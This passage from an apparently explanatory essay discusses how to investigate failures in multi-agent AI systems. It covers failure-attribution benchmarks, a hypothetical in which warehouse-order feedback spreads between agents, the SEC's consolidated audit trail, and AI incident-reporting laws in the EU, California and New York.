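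Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Its makers took successful runs, inserted an error and kept those that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause (*ReCast*, 2026). On a sample of these, DeFA finds the right step 80.3% of the time. But artificial errors can be too easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looks at each step in isolation. In one of the benchmark's agent systems, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, which could read the whole run, found it in 58.8%.

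Models trained on the answers had learned to find the inserted error by where the agent's written reasoning stops, which in that system is right after the error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the untrained ones they tested lost at most 9. DeFA uses untrained general models, so it may be less affected. Its lower score on Who&When is still a better guide to real incidents, because nobody planted the errors in that dataset.

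Even a perfect score would not help much with identifying feedback. Suppose agents place ten extra orders, eight of which are enough to empty the bearings warehouse, and each order after the first is placed only because the previous one lowered the count. Cancelling the fifth order would also prevent the five after it, leaving four. Cancelling any of the first eight would keep the warehouse from running out, so all eight are decisive. The rule picks the earliest, which belongs to the agent that read the false report. This helps investigators find the trigger, but doesn't show them that each order led to the next.

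Now suppose all ten agents respond to the false report and ignore the count. Cancelling any one order leaves nine, and the warehouse still runs out. No single order is decisive, so the method has no right answer.

The number of decisive steps would therefore be evidence about the cause, at least if the warehouse runs out before the last order. If it took all ten orders to empty it, every order would be decisive in both cases. Zhang and colleagues keep only the earliest decisive step, so they lose this number. Their definition also assumes that after one step is corrected, all later actions are made correct too, but an investigator of feedback needs to know what the other agents would actually have done. And their model lets only one agent act at a time, which suits a team working through a task better than a busy market.

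Calling these orders errors is also a problem, because each agent followed reasonable instructions. What counts as a mistake depends on what the analyst thinks the agents should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had contributed to a failure in 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of the right strategy, such as whether an agent should search the web first or write code. The paper recommends ranking the possible causes instead of naming one. The ranking shows which steps reviewers agree on, which helps developers decide what to repair first, but it doesn't measure how much each step contributed.

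The most useful part of DeFA for an investigator is probably its map of which steps used which earlier ones, because it could show how a false claim or a habit spread. But the map depends on a language model's reading of the log, so someone would have to check the important links against the records.

### A complete record of share trading

Share trading is an early example of what it takes to join records across many companies. On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the flash crash, the SEC proposed a *consolidated audit trail* for US shares and stock options, and it adopted the rule in July 2012. Exchanges and brokers must report every order and each change, cancellation, transfer to another firm and completed trade. A code identifies the customer, so an investigator can follow one trader's orders across brokers and exchanges. Brokers' clocks must generally be within 50 milliseconds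 of official time.

The SEC did not approve a detailed plan until November 2016. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, brokers began reporting in June 2020, and the full customer database was not due until May 2024, fourteen years after the crash. By then, the central system had an annual budget of about $250 million, several times the original estimate. Exchanges and brokers fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement.

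The other long dispute was about privacy. The original design would have collected customers' Social Security numbers and dates of birth, and critics warned that hackers would target such a database. The SEC dropped the Social Security numbers from the design in 2020. Investors sued in 2024, arguing that the government was searching their records without a warrant. In February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers.

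Removing the names did little to hinder the search for feedback. An investigator can check whether one trader's orders regularly follow another's by knowing which orders came from the same account, without knowing who owns it. If a name becomes important later, the regulator can ask the broker. Agent records could work the same way, with permanent codes in the shared log and the owners' identities held elsewhere.

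The audit trail also doesn't cover futures, where the flash crash began, because its scope follows the SEC's jurisdiction. Anyone investigating a similar crash today would still have to match the trail with the futures exchange's own records.

The audit trail also doesn't record what a trader saw before placing an order, and neither did the futures records from 2010. Operators of agents could fill this gap by logging everything that enters a model. The harder parts will probably be the ones that delayed the audit trail, such as common identifiers, accurate clocks and agreement on who pays.

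### What the law makes companies report

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document relevant information about serious incidents and report it without undue delay, but it doesn't list the records they must keep. A voluntary code of practice is more specific. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft that asks for the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, including the outputs that led to the incident. The final version, from July 2025, also covers the inputs behind those outputs, and it asks companies to keep their documentation for at least five years.

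If another agent's message was among those inputs, the report should mention it. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring interaction data. But the duty applies to model developers and covers only what they can find out. The Act's logging rules for high-risk systems would apply to more companies, but lawmakers have postponed them until at least December 2027.

A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. The report must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short plain-language description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law requires a company to hand over logs of what its agents read from other agents.

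The thresholds leave out most failures like the one in the bearings example. An empty warehouse is not a critical safety incident in California or a serious incident under the EU's definition, which covers harms such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. The duties would also fall on the wrong companies in such a case, because the laws are aimed at the companies that built the models, while the manufacturers and the supplier hold the evidence of who reacted to whom.

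Voluntary sharing is unlikely to make up for this. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases mostly contain failures that were already public, and that companies keep subtler ones hidden to protect their reputations. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents fully, since a detailed log could be used against them.

### Matching records to questions

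An investigator doesn't need the same access for every question.

| Question | Records needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| What was the trigger? | Time-stamped inputs from outside the group, including news, instructions, faults and launches of new agents | Logs of the agents that acted first, and the outside source's own records |
| Was there contagion? | What each agent read before it acted and who had produced it, including agents that read it and did not join | Logs from several companies, joined by common identifiers and clocks |
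| Was there a common cause? | Model versions, instructions, suppliers, tasks and shared inputs | Confidential documentation from developers and operators |
| How much was amplification? | All of the above, plus agents' settings and the state of their tools over time | The ability to rerun the agents without one another's influence, or a suitable natural experiment |

The first question is usually the easiest to answer, because a few companies may hold all the relevant records. The source's own records matter because they can show whether the agents had influenced the source.

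Investigating contagion requires more companies to cooperate, but they don't always have to reveal the content of their logs. An investigator can often begin with codes that show which agent wrote an item, which agents read it and when. The companies could keep the text sealed and open only the few messages that seem to have mattered. This reduces the privacy problem but doesn't remove it, because a list of who dealt with whom can still reveal a company's suppliers or plans. It also costs less, because codes and times take up far less space than every web page an agent has read.

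Investigating common causes involves trade secrets more directly, because two companies may not want each other to know which model they use or how they have instructed it. A neutral investigator could compare the details in confidence and report only, for example, that six of ten agents shared a model. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work at a developer's offices or through a restricted connection to the model, much as METR did at OpenAI.

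Amplification is the hardest to measure, because it requires a counterfactual run and the agents may belong to ten different companies. The companies might not have to share their agents, though. An investigator could use the supplier's records to work out what the stock count would have been without the extra orders, then send each manufacturer the morning's data with that count instead. Each manufacturer would rerun its own agent twenty times and report only how often it placed an extra order. An agent that did so in five of the twenty runs would count as a quarter of an order. The sum of these fractions is the expected number of extra orders without feedback, which was one in the original example. Amplification is the difference between that number and the ten orders actually placed.

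Every developer has an interest in what the investigation finds, so the investigator would have to check that each had loaded the right model version and instructions. Developers would also need to have kept these in a usable form, which OpenAI chose not to do with the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. A retention rule could require developers to preserve a sealed copy that only an investigation could reopen.

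Some companies will refuse to take part or can't be found, especially in open environments, but a partial test can still be useful. Suppose six of the ten manufacturers take part, and five of their agents never place an extra order when the count stays up. At least five of the ten orders were then amplification. Any number of the four untested agents' orders could also have been reactions to the falling count, so the investigator can report that amplification accounted for between five and nine orders.
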